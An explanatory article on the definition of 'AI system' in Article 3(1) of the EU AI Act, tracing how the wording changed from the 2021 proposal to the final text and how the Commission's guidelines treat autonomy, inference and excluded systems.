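# The definition of "AI system" in the EU AI Act: how it was drafted and what it covers

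## What does the definition say, and what depends on it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation that sets common rules for placing artificial intelligence on the EU market and using it there. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds companies and public bodies in the EU, and those elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. Most of its rules apply to "AI systems", a term that Article 3(1) defines in a single sentence.

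The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans some practices outright. The European Commission counts nine, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, since 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps that undress real people in pictures without their consent. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III (sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring people for credit), or because it is part of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a toy or a lift, and the product's safety depends on it. Providers, meaning those who develop a system and put it on the market, must assess its risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible. A system listed in Annex III can be excluded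 from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document why.

For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act mostly requires that people know they are talking to a machine or looking at something a machine made. Everything else counts as minimal risk. The Commission says this category covers the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU, and gives spam filters as an example.

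The Commission describes this remainder as free of rules, which is nearly right. Under Article 4, as rewritten by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), everyone who provides an AI system or uses one professionally must do something to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The same amending law lets them process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where they strictly need it to find and correct harmful bias. Both provisions apply even to the maker of a spam filter, if the filter counts as an AI system. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models on which chatbots run, are covered by a separate chapter.

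The Act's prohibitions, high-risk duties and transparency duties apply only to software that meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Suppose a benefits office writes a program that refuses anyone who has moved house more than twice in a year. The rule might be cruel and affect thousands of people, and access to public benefits is the kind of use that concerned lawmakers. But if officials wrote the rule and the computer merely carries it out, the program is probably not an AI system, and none of those prohibitions or duties would apply. Other law still could, because Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with the latest changes marked, leaves data protection and consumer law in place. Article 2 also excludes some software that meets the definition, such as systems that serve only military purposes or only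 scientific research.

### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements. The guidelines also include a useful test case, a spam filter trained on emails that people had labelled "spam" or "not spam". The left-hand column below quotes the law from the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3*.

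| Wording | In the spam filter | Required? | Does ordinary software have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | It runs on a mail server | Yes | Yes |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It sorts each message without asking anyone | Yes | Often |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It may keep learning when users press "report spam" | No | Rarely |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | It should sort as few messages wrongly as possible | Yes | Yes |
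| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It works from patterns in old messages to judge new ones | Yes | No |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | It estimates how likely spam is, then decides | Yes | Yes |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The message lands in the junk folder | Yes | Yes |

Most of these rows do little to distinguish AI systems from other software. A payroll program also runs on a machine, serves a goal, produces a result and changes something in the world by moving money. The Commission concedes in the guidelines that software has produced predictions for decades and that systems without AI can make recommendations.

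A system's "objectives" differ from what the Act calls its intended purpose. The filter's objective is internal, such as a low error rate, which its developers may have written into the training procedure as a quantity to minimise. Its intended purpose is the use for which the provider sells it, such as keeping a company's inboxes clean. An objective can also be implicit, when nobody wrote it down and one can only infer it from the training data or the system's behaviour.

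Adaptiveness means that a system keeps changing its behaviour by learning while people use it. It is optional because the definition uses the word "may". A spam filter that stops learning on the day of its release is still an AI system, even though it lacks the adaptiveness of one that updates itself with every "report spam" click.

A system must have autonomy to meet the definition, but the bar looks low. *Recital 12* of the Act describes autonomy only as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A payroll program that runs unattended overnight also has some independence of this kind.

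That leaves inference as the main test of whether software is an AI system. The recital calls it "a key characteristic of AI systems" and uses the word for both the process of obtaining outputs from inputs, which the spam filter goes through each time a message arrives, and the ability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", as happened when the developers trained the filter. The recital also says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". For example, an administrator might type in a list of forbidden words and have the mail server bin every message that contains one. Her filter does the same job as the trained one, and on some days it will bin exactly the same messages, but it falls outside the definition because it has no learned model and makes no inferences of its own.

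### Learning from data and reasoning from rules

Recital 12 names two families of techniques that make inference possible. The first, machine learning, covers methods by which a system derives its model from data. The spam filter learns from labelled examples. Other systems look for groups in unlabelled data, such as a program that clusters chemical compounds by similarity for drug researchers. Still others learn by trial and error from a reward, such as a robot arm that practises grasping.

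Logic- and knowledge-based approaches need no training data. People encode facts and rules, and the program combines them to reach conclusions about a new case. The classic example is the early expert system for medical diagnosis, which used specialists' knowledge to infer a likely disease from a patient's symptoms. AI in this sense can't be equated with learning, since people write the expert system's rules, just as they write the administrator's word list. The reasoning is supposed to separate the two, but that distinction is hard to draw in real software. Lawmakers have kept the wide view. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official published form of the Digital Omnibus, added a catalogue of types of AI system for the bodies that certify high-risk products, and it gave symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation a code of their own.

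Two older statistical methods matter for what follows. One is linear regression, which estimates a number by adding up weighted factors. To estimate the rent of a flat, it might start from a base amount, add a fixed number of euros per square metre and subtract a fixed number for each year of the building's age. The computer picks the weights that bring the estimates closest to rents already on record, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors.

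Logistic regression does the same adding-up for a yes-or-no question, and then converts the total into a probability. If z is the weighted sum, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which stays between 0 and 1 however large or small z gets. A toy spam filter with invented numbers might start at z = −3, add 2 if the message contains the word "prize", and add 1.5 if the sender is unknown. A message with neither feature gets a spam probability of about 5%. With both, z comes to 0.5 and the probability to about 62%.

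In a trained filter, the computer calculates the −3, the 2 and the 1.5 from thousands of labelled messages. The administrator could also pick the same numbers on a hunch, and her program would then run the identical formula. On a plain reading of Recital 12, the trained filter is an AI system because it derives a model from data, while her program carries out a rule that a person made and so falls outside the definition. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether a program is an AI system. Not everyone accepts this reading for methods this simple and this old. The Commission's guidelines name linear and logistic regression in a passage on what falls outside the definition, and that passage is the source of the dispute over credit scores.

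### Which texts bind

Article 3(1) is binding law in every member state, and national authorities and courts must apply it as written. A recital is part of the preamble, where the lawmakers give their reasons. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, a recital has no binding force by itself, though courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. That is the usual position in EU law. It matters here because Article 3(1) gives little detail. The article doesn't mention machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and it doesn't exclude rules written by people alone. Those details are in Recital 12, which a judge can use to decide what "infers" means but not to override the article.

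The guidelines rank lower still. Article 96 of the Act required the Commission to write them, and it published them in February 2025 and issued the final version that July. The Commission states in them that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. However, Article 99 requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they enforce the Act's penalties. A company that relies on them therefore has a decent argument to put to a regulator, but no guarantee of winning in court.

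Questions usually reach the Court of Justice through a national judge, who pauses a case, asks what a piece of EU law means, and must then follow the answer. Smith (2026), writing in May in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, knew of two such requests that invoke the AI Act's substantive provisions. Both come from the Sofia District Court and concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes one case, in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills and he objected to their automated calculation. The other is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare his report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the judge's ten questions in that case. The judge first asks whether such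 software is a high-risk AI system, but does not ask in any of the ten what an AI system is.

The definition could still matter in a case like the one about the phone bills. Article 86 covers only decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. If the company's software just multiplies minutes by a tariff, it probably doesn't infer anything and so isn't an AI system, in which case the customer's argument would fail regardless of risk.

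### Dates

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the first eight prohibitions. Most of the other rules followed on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses should have started on that day as well, with those for Annex I products a year later, but the Digital Omnibus pushed both back: to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards are still mostly missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records the publication of just one that month, on quality management. (The briefing also dates the adoption of the Omnibus to 29 May 2026. The official text has Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the act itself on 8 July,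 so "May" is probably a slip for "June".)

The Omnibus did not change Article 3(1). Its only changes to the Act's definitions were to revise "safety component" and add two categories of company size. The revision narrows the Act's reach, because AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. In 2026, lawmakers thus sought to reduce the Act's burden by narrowing and postponing the high-risk tier.

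Many existing systems will remain exempt even after the new dates, because the duties apply to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that leaves the design of an old scoring system unchanged could therefore avoid the duties for years, whether or not the system counts as AI. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

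## How did the wording change between 2021 and 2024, and why?

An EU regulation normally starts as a proposal from the Commission. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, and the directly elected European Parliament each adopt a position, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, each institution entered the trilogues with a different definition of an AI system. The final text draws most on a fourth definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are not legally binding. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a month before the negotiators reached a deal.

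Two programs from the benefits office mentioned earlier help to compare the versions. One is the rule that officials wrote, which refuses anyone who has moved house more than twice in a year. The other is a logistic regression that the office fitted to old claims. It estimates the chance that a new claim is fraudulent and refuses the claim if the estimate is above 80%.

| Version | What sets an AI system apart | Covers the written rule? | Covers the regression? |
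|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Use of a technique listed in Annex I | Arguable | Yes |
| Council, December 2022 | Inference, by machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | No | Yes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Autonomy | Probably | Yes |
| OECD, November 2023 | Inference, by any technique | Arguable | Yes |
| Final text, 2024 | Inference, as Recital 12 explains it | Probably not | Yes on a plain reading, but disputed since |

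### The Commission's list

The Commission proposed to define an AI system as software developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I. The software also had to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people. This second condition excluded very little software, so what counted as an AI system depended mostly on the list.

*AI Regulation*, a blog post from May 2021, reproduces the list's three entries. Entry (a) covered machine learning of every kind, and entry (b) covered logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems. Entry (c) read "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Bayesian estimation revises a probability as new data come in, and search and optimisation methods look through many possible solutions for a good one, as a route planner does. The Commission would have been able to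 update the list by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The benefits office's regression would have qualified under both (a) and (c). It is less clear whether the office's written rule would have qualified under (b). A single condition about house moves is hardly an expert system, but the Commission had set no minimum complexity for that entry, so a lawyer could have argued either way.

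Most of the complaints were about entry (c). Trincado Castán's *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (2024), a law article that compares the drafts, notes that almost any software relies on such methods. Read literally, the proposal covered even a shopkeeper's spreadsheet that averages the last three months' sales to suggest how much to order. The spreadsheet uses a statistical approach, for an objective the shopkeeper chose, to produce a recommendation that affects what ends up on the shelves.

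In December 2021 Barczentewicz and Mueller argued against the breadth of the Commission's definition on economic grounds in *More Than Meets The AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They argued that the Commission had in effect written a law on software in general, which would impose significant costs on the European economy and damage the Commission's own targets for digitalisation. They thought a narrower definition would be cheaper and better targeted. Trincado Castán gives compliance cost estimates ranging from about €5,000 to €400,000, but adds that their precision is controversial. He also reports concerns that small companies would suffer most, and that medical device makers and financial firms were already heavily regulated. The trade associations DigitalEurope and Developers Alliance, along with Intel and IBM, were among those who told the Commission that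 its definition was too broad.

Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS and Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution answered this in *What's in a Name?* (2023), pointing out that the Act imposes no duties on most of what it calls AI. By the Commission's estimate, fewer than 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Renda and Engler counted Annex I as a further filter, which is hard to accept given entry (c), but their argument from risk does not depend on it. The Commission has since repeated that argument in paragraph 63 of its guidelines.

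The risk tiers work well for the shopkeeper. Stock control isn't a listed high-risk use, so her spreadsheet could count as an AI system with little effect on her. But access to public benefits is a listed use, and the tiers filter out almost nothing there. Once the benefits office's program counts as AI, it faces the heaviest duties, however simple its arithmetic. The same is true of a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by a weighted average of their exam marks. The exclusion for listed systems that pose no significant risk may cover a program that only sorts files into folders, but a program that refuses claims by itself would be unlikely to qualify. So the critics were right that the definition matters a good deal for listed uses. Whether it does harm there depends on whether simple software in sensitive uses should carry these duties, which was the underlying disagreement.

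### The Council adds inference

Eighteen member states sent written comments on the first part of the proposal in autumn 2021, and not all of them wanted a narrower definition. Italy objected that the word "software" might exclude AI built purely in hardware (Council of the European Union, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021).

Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, used the comments to draft a first compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) prints it beside the Commission's version. The compromise added the word "infers" to the definition. An AI system now had to use "learning, reasoning or modelling" to work out how to achieve its objectives, and still had to use a technique from Annex I. Slovenia said it wanted to exclude "more traditional software systems that are normally not considered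 as artificial intelligence".

The Council of the European Union then reworked the draft for another year. It added a requirement of "a certain level" of autonomy, then changed this to "elements" of autonomy in a 2022 draft for clarity and precision. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The adopted text, which the Council published in 2022 as *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dropped Annex I and the power to amend it. It defined an AI system as one that "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

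The Council kept entries (a) and (b) of the old list and deleted (c), but moved the contents of (c) into two new recitals explaining the remaining techniques. Recital 6a described learning as a computational process that optimises a model's parameters from data, and its examples included statistical methods such as logistic regression. Search and optimisation appeared in both recitals. Trincado Castán reads the change as a real but modest narrowing, because a statistical method would count only if somebody used it to build a machine learning system or a logic- and knowledge-based one. That wouldn't have helped the benefits office, because fitting weights to old claims is learning as recital 6a described it.

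The Council added a sentence to recital 6 excluding rules "defined solely by natural persons". That sentence survives almost unchanged in Recital 12 of the final Act, and it probably narrowed the definition more than the deletion of Annex I did. It put the benefits office's written rule outside the law but left its regression inside, though the office can use either to refuse people the same benefit.

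The Council's Article 4 still allowed the Commission to specify and update the techniques, but only through implementing acts, over which the member states have more control.

The employers' federation BusinessEurope called the focused definition "highly positive" but still feared that the Act as a whole would hold back the use of AI in Europe.

### The case against narrowing

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, had warned against this direction in a March 2022 essay for *Wired*. *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, a summary from her university, the Hertie School, quotes her as calling it "a problem" to restrict the definition to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning that people ordinarily think of as intelligent. She feared a lack of oversight, and also that the wrong definition "might push companies and governments to use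 the second-best system. Or third." The summary links this second warning to a definition that is too broad, probably by mistake, because only a narrow definition gives anyone a reason to choose a worse system that falls outside it. According to the same summary, Bryson wanted a simple, broad definition.

Renda and Engler set out the argument in more detail after reading the Council's text. They wrote that a narrow definition would be better if only machine learning threatened people's rights, but simpler software can too. A mistake in someone's records can ruin the result of even the most rudimentary automated process, and researchers have documented racial and gender bias in computer programs since the 1970s. Machine learning's opacity doesn't justify a narrow definition either, because a claimant who gets no explanation can't understand a linear regression any better than a neural network.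 Renda and Engler conceded that complex methods may make such problems more frequent or harder to fix, but denied that simple methods are harmless.

Renda and Engler's point about evasion is that a developer could train a model with machine learning, write it out as step-by-step code and present it as ordinary software, because the finished model may look much like any other formula. The Council's wording partly addressed this, since a rule derived from training data wasn't "solely" defined by people, but a regulator would first have to find out whether the rule came from training data. Renda and Engler also foresaw trouble with products that combine learned models and expert systems, because a provider might have to assess one part of its product and could ignore the other.

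Some campaigners thought even the Commission's version was too narrow. Trincado Castán counts AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates automated decisions, among them. In August 2021 the group suggested that the law cover algorithmic and automated decision-making in general. On this view, any list of techniques encourages developers to look for one that isn't on it. The objection applies more strongly to the Council's text, which put two families of techniques into the definition and expressly excluded rules written by people.

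In March 2022 a draft opinion for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee went further than the Council did. It proposed to leave out logic- and knowledge-based approaches as well and keep little beyond machine learning, whose results are harder to foresee and explain. One research group had already given the Commission a reason to doubt this. Expert systems are good at explaining their advice, so users may follow wrong advice because the explanation sounds plausible.

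Supporters of a broad definition and supporters of a narrow one both appealed to technological neutrality, the principle that law shouldn't favour one technology over another. The first group argued that naming specific techniques violated the principle. The second replied that neutrality allows different rules for technologies with different effects, and that it would be just as unfair to apply rules meant for new risks to ordinary software. The principle can't resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the risks differ.

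A better reply to Bryson's side is that other laws already cover simple automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions, including for decisions authorised by a national law that provides safeguards, but it applies whatever the technique, so it covers the benefits office's written rule as well as the regression. The Council stressed in recital 5a of its text that the Act would leave data protection, consumer and employment law fully in force.

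However, the same recital weakens the reply. The Council wrote there that the Act was meant to make existing rights more effective by requiring safeguards such as technical documentation and record-keeping. Someone refused by the written rule would keep those rights, but she might have to show that the rule was unlawful without the records that a provider of a high-risk AI system must keep. The GDPR right also doesn't help her if an official takes the program's advice and makes the final decision, while the high-risk duties can still apply to a program that only advises.

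### Parliament drops the techniques

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Like the Council, it removed Annex I, but it did not name any techniques in its place. It defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and able to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition did not use the verb "infers".

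Parliament had largely gone back to the OECD's 2019 definition, and it explained in its recital 6 that it wanted the Act to match the work of international organisations. It dropped "content", which the OECD's definition didn't include, from the list of outputs, but noted in the recital that content counts as a prediction. Without that note, the definition might have seemed to miss chatbots and image generators, only a few months after ChatGPT was released.

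The drawback of Parliament's definition was its vague boundary. Parliament wrote in the recital that "learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities" distinguish AI from simpler software, but required none of them in the article itself. Autonomy was the only remaining element that might have separated the two, and Parliament required about as little of it as the final Recital 12 does, so even the benefits office's rule would probably have counted as AI. Trincado Castán doubts that the definition could have separated AI from simple software at all. Parliament's version came closest to what Bryson wanted, although a company's lawyers could have used the recital to argue that its software wasn't covered.

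### The OECD's revision and the final text

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives and is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It approved new wording on 8 November 2023, during the trilogues. In an article explaining the changes, the OECD gave technical reasons and a strategic one, which was to align with rule-making elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan.

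Much of the new wording was already in the EU's own drafts. Trincado Castán traces "content" to the Commission, the ability to infer to the Council, and both "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical" environments to Parliament. EU institutions had helped to shape the OECD's definition before the EU's negotiators turned to it as an international definition.

The word "content" made it clear that the definition covers generative AI. "Physical" replaced "real" because virtual environments are also real, in the sense that a system can act in them and get a response. Some academics worried that "implicit" objectives could be read to include science-fiction scenarios in which an AI has goals of its own. The OECD gives more ordinary examples. A self-driving system may be programmed to obey traffic rules without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives, and a language model acquires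 some of its objectives by imitating human text.

The OECD explained "infers" more loosely than the Council had used it. The Council required a system to use particular techniques to infer how to achieve its objectives. Under the OECD's explanation, a system infers how to generate outputs when it computes an output from an input through one or more models and algorithms. A trained neural network does this when it labels a photo, and the benefits office's regression does it with every claim. The written rule might do it too, if a single condition counts as a model. The OECD also noted that the input can include rules and that people may provide them.

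The EU negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023 and adopted most of the OECD's sentence. The OECD had moved autonomy and adaptiveness into a separate sentence, which only observes that AI systems differ in both. The negotiators' one substantive change was to put autonomy back into the definition itself, where it reads as a requirement. They used the old phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", part of which the OECD had just dropped because readers might take it to describe a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

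The negotiators drew heavily on earlier drafts for Recital 12. The wish to align with international organisations comes from Parliament. The exclusion of systems based on rules defined solely by people comes from the Council, as do the two families of techniques. The phrase "learning, reasoning or modelling" goes back to the Slovenian draft of 2021. But the techniques moved from the binding article to a recital, and the examples of particular statistical methods disappeared.

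The definition probably excludes the benefits office's written rule and, on a plain reading, includes its regression. This is close to what the Council wanted.

Both camps could accept this for practical reasons. An international definition helps companies that sell the same product in several countries, and the EU hoped other governments would copy its law. Without a list in the article, lawmakers also don't have to amend the Act whenever researchers invent a new technique. The match with the United States was imperfect, because President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 used a definition based on the OECD's 2019 version, which the OECD replaced nine days later.

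The third reason is probably that "infers" is ambiguous. Those who wanted a narrow law could point to the verb itself and to the exclusion in Recital 12. Supporters of a broad law had removed the required techniques and kept expert systems in, and they could cite the OECD for the view that inference is little more than running an input through a model. Bryson (2025), at least, seems content with the Act as a whole, calling it "a rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation*.

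In the negotiations, the Commission gave up the power it had requested in 2021 to change the list of techniques by law. Instead, it must explain in guidelines where inference begins.

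## Where do autonomy and inference draw the line?

In late 2024, before issuing the guidelines, the Commission asked the public which parts of the definition needed explaining. About 380 organisations and individuals replied. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) reports how they rated the need to clarify each of the seven elements, on a scale from 1 to 10. Inference received a 10 from 142 respondents, and autonomy received an 8 or higher from 205, over 61% of those who answered. Far fewer respondents saw a need to clarify "a machine-based system", which 125 rated 1.

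The sample leans towards business, with industry bodies, AI providers and organisations that use AI making up 47% of respondents and ordinary citizens under 6%. Many respondents wanted the Commission to exclude rule-based programs and simple statistical models, often because such software doesn't learn after its release. That is a weak reason under the final Act, which makes adaptiveness optional. Others feared that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to escape scrutiny. CEPS recommended a complexity threshold and a list of systems that fall outside the definition, but the guidelines contain many examples and no threshold.

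### Autonomy excludes almost nothing

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system must have some autonomy to count as an AI system. The guidelines describe a scale from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that need no human involvement, and only those at the manual end are excluded. A system that needs someone to enter data but then produces an output by itself is autonomous enough, because no human specified that output exactly.

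A pocket calculator passes on this reading, because its user types 17 × 23 and gets 391 without having specified 391. The benefits office's written rule passes too, since a clerk enters the number of house moves and the program returns the refusal. It is hard to say what would fail, though a crane that moves only while its operator holds the lever might, or a text editor that just shows the letters someone types. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, a workshop paper from August 2026, Villalobos-Quesada also has trouble naming software that lacks autonomy. She also asks whether the test applies to the whole system or to each operation it performs, which neither the Act nor the guidelines settle.

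The Commission further weakens autonomy as a separate test by writing that a system's capacity to infer is "key to bring about its autonomy". If so, any system that infers also has some autonomy, and the autonomy requirement excludes no system that passes the inference test.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for financial firms, had asked for a much higher bar for autonomy. Its *AI Act consultation definition of AI system and prohibited practices* argued that a model is not autonomous if it relies entirely on people for its design and training and can't take decisions that directly influence the final user. But people prepare the data and choose the features for many machine learning models. A recruitment tool that ranks applicants for a manager could fall outside the definition on these grounds, although recruitment is a listed high-risk use and Article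 3(1) expressly counts "recommendations" as outputs. The Commission was right not to follow this suggestion.

### Should adaptiveness be compulsory?

The law firm Linklaters complains in its commentary *EU* that "varying levels" and "may" make it unclear which elements of the definition are mandatory. The Commission answers that autonomy is mandatory but adaptiveness is not. AFME wanted to change "may" to "does" in "may exhibit adaptiveness", to exclude systems that could keep learning but whose owners don't let them.

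While lawmakers were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, Germany's main industry federation similarly asked them to state in Article 3 that adaptivity is an essential characteristic of AI (BDI, 2026). The federation wanted to separate AI from static software components that existing product law already covers. The lawmakers did not change the definition.

The change could have excluded much of what people ordinarily call AI from the definition. Developers often freeze a model after training it, so its behaviour changes only when they release an update. A spam filter that stops learning at release would be excluded, as would a frozen model that looks for tumours in scans. A chatbot's underlying language model usually has fixed weights between updates too. Providers could also easily avoid the law by switching off continuous learning and releasing a retrained model every month.

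However, BDI's wording may be broader than BDI intended. It would count a system as adaptive if it can adjust its "parameters or behaviour" in response to new input data. Almost any program behaves differently when its input changes, so a court could read the phrase as excluding very little. On either reading, the EU would have moved away from the international definition it had just adopted, because the OECD's *AI system definition update* describes adaptiveness as an additional feature of some AI systems, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

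The Commission is not entirely consistent about this. In paragraph 41 of the guidelines, it introduces the exclusions by explaining that some systems can infer but may still fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". The capacity to adjust output sounds much like adaptiveness. A provider whose model does not learn after deployment could cite paragraph 41 to claim an exclusion, and a regulator could respond with paragraph 23, where the Commission says that such learning is not decisive.

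### When does a system infer?

Recital 12 uses "infer" in two senses, producing outputs from inputs and deriving models from data. The first does little to distinguish AI systems from other software, because even payroll programs produce outputs from inputs. The European Commission therefore relies mostly on the second. It divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, a distinction for which it cites the explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) published that March to clarify its own definition. Deriving models belongs mainly to the building phase, and producing outputs mainly to the use phase. The Commission reads the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, in which developers apply what it calls AI techniques, meaning machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

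This reading explains why a frozen spam filter counts as an AI system, since the Commission says that an element of the definition need not be present in both the building phase and the use phase. It also has some support in Recital 12, which mentions techniques that enable inference "while building an AI system". The wording of Article 3(1) fits less well. A system that infers "from the input it receives" sounds like one in use, and during training a separate program usually derives the model.

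Expert systems are even more awkward, because nobody derives a model from data when building one, and the reasoning starts only when someone enters a new case. The Commission gets around this by saying they "learn from knowledge" that experts have encoded, which stretches the word "learn" a long way. Inference happens mostly before release in machine learning but mostly after it in expert systems, so a single test based on the building phase can't easily cover both.

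Villalobos-Quesada tested the definition on SPIDeRR, a program not yet in use that estimates from an online questionnaire how likely someone with joint or muscle complaints is to have a rheumatic disease. Researchers chose the factors, and a computer calculated their weights from earlier answers by logistic regression. The weights then stay fixed. She finds autonomy and inference during development but little or none after release, because the program only applies a set formula to data that a user enters, and a person could do the calculation by hand. She notes that one could argue that a law about products on the market should focus mainly on what a product does in use. She concludes that it is uncertain whether SPIDeRR meets the definition.

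The Commission's reading supports including SPIDeRR more strongly than Villalobos-Quesada suggests. Nobody specified SPIDeRR's output, and its weights come from training. Its fixed formula can't be what excludes it, since a neural network that labels X-rays also runs a fixed formula after training, which could also be calculated by hand given enough time. The Commission lists diagnostic systems trained on medical images among its examples of AI. One of the exclusions could still apply to SPIDeRR, but Villalobos-Quesada thinks it matches none of the Commission's examples of excluded systems.

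Whether inference can be the main test for separating AI systems from other software depends on another phrase in Recital 12. According to the recital, an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The "or" suggests that any one of the three is enough, as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

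"Modelling" describes a lot of ordinary software. An engineer's spreadsheet models the load on a bridge, and a tax calculator models the tax code. "Reasoning" is nearly as broad. The Commission says its understanding of inference is compatible with an international technical standard that defines it as deriving conclusions from known premises, which can be rules or raw data. A payroll program does this when it applies the overtime rule to someone's hours. Only the recital's exclusion of rules defined solely by people keeps the payroll program out of the Act, but people also write an expert system's rules. The difference between the two programs seems to be how many rules there are and how freely the program combines them, and the Act sets no minimum for either.

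### Testing the exclusions

The Commission tries to fill the gap with four groups of systems that fall outside the definition.

| Group | Examples in the guidelines | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical optimisation | Learned approximations of clouds or turbulence inside a weather simulation; sharing out satellite bandwidth | They make an established method faster or more efficient |
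| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed instructions or only describe data |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses minimax search | They apply predefined rules without learning from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting a share price by repeating its historical average | A basic statistical rule can match their performance |

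The second group is the least problematic. A dashboard that shows average sales by region describes past sales and leaves the manager to decide how to respond. The Commission stresses that the dashboard doesn't recommend which products to promote. This distinction is sensible, although by the Commission's own account a recommendation alone can't turn a dashboard into AI.

The weather example is harder to reconcile with the building-phase reading. A weather simulation uses physical laws to calculate how air and heat move, but some processes, such as droplet formation in clouds, take too long to compute in full. Developers can train a machine learning model to approximate those processes and feed its estimates back into the simulation. The model has learned from data, so it infers in the sense the Commission prefers. The Commission excludes it because it only speeds up a calculation that scientists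 already knew how to do. That may be a good reason for light regulation, but it concerns the purpose of the learning, while the test in Recital 12 is only whether learning, reasoning or modelling takes place.

The Commission excludes a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and then allocates power and bandwidth accordingly. A few pages later, it gives as an example of AI a system that estimates energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and customers' habits. Both systems predict demand on a network from data. The satellite system also acts on its predictions, so if anything it has the stronger claim to be AI. The Commission notes that the satellite system performs about as well as established methods, whereas the energy system finds complex correlations, but neither is a criterion in the legal definition.

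There is a similar conflict over chess programs that don't learn. A minimax program looks several moves ahead and scores each resulting position by a rule of thumb, such as counting each side's remaining pieces. It picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on this kind of search. The Commission excludes such programs because they apply predefined rules and don't need to learn from data.

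Logic- and knowledge-based approaches don't need to learn from data either, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among them. It names sorting, searching and matching as operations by which an AI system can reason, yet it excludes databases that sort and filter. Excluding the chess program could be defended on the ground that it contains little expert knowledge, since Recital 12 refers to "encoded knowledge", but the Commission doesn't give that reason. Lawmakers have since made the exclusion harder to defend by giving search and optimisation its own code in the 2026 catalogue of AI types for certification bodies.

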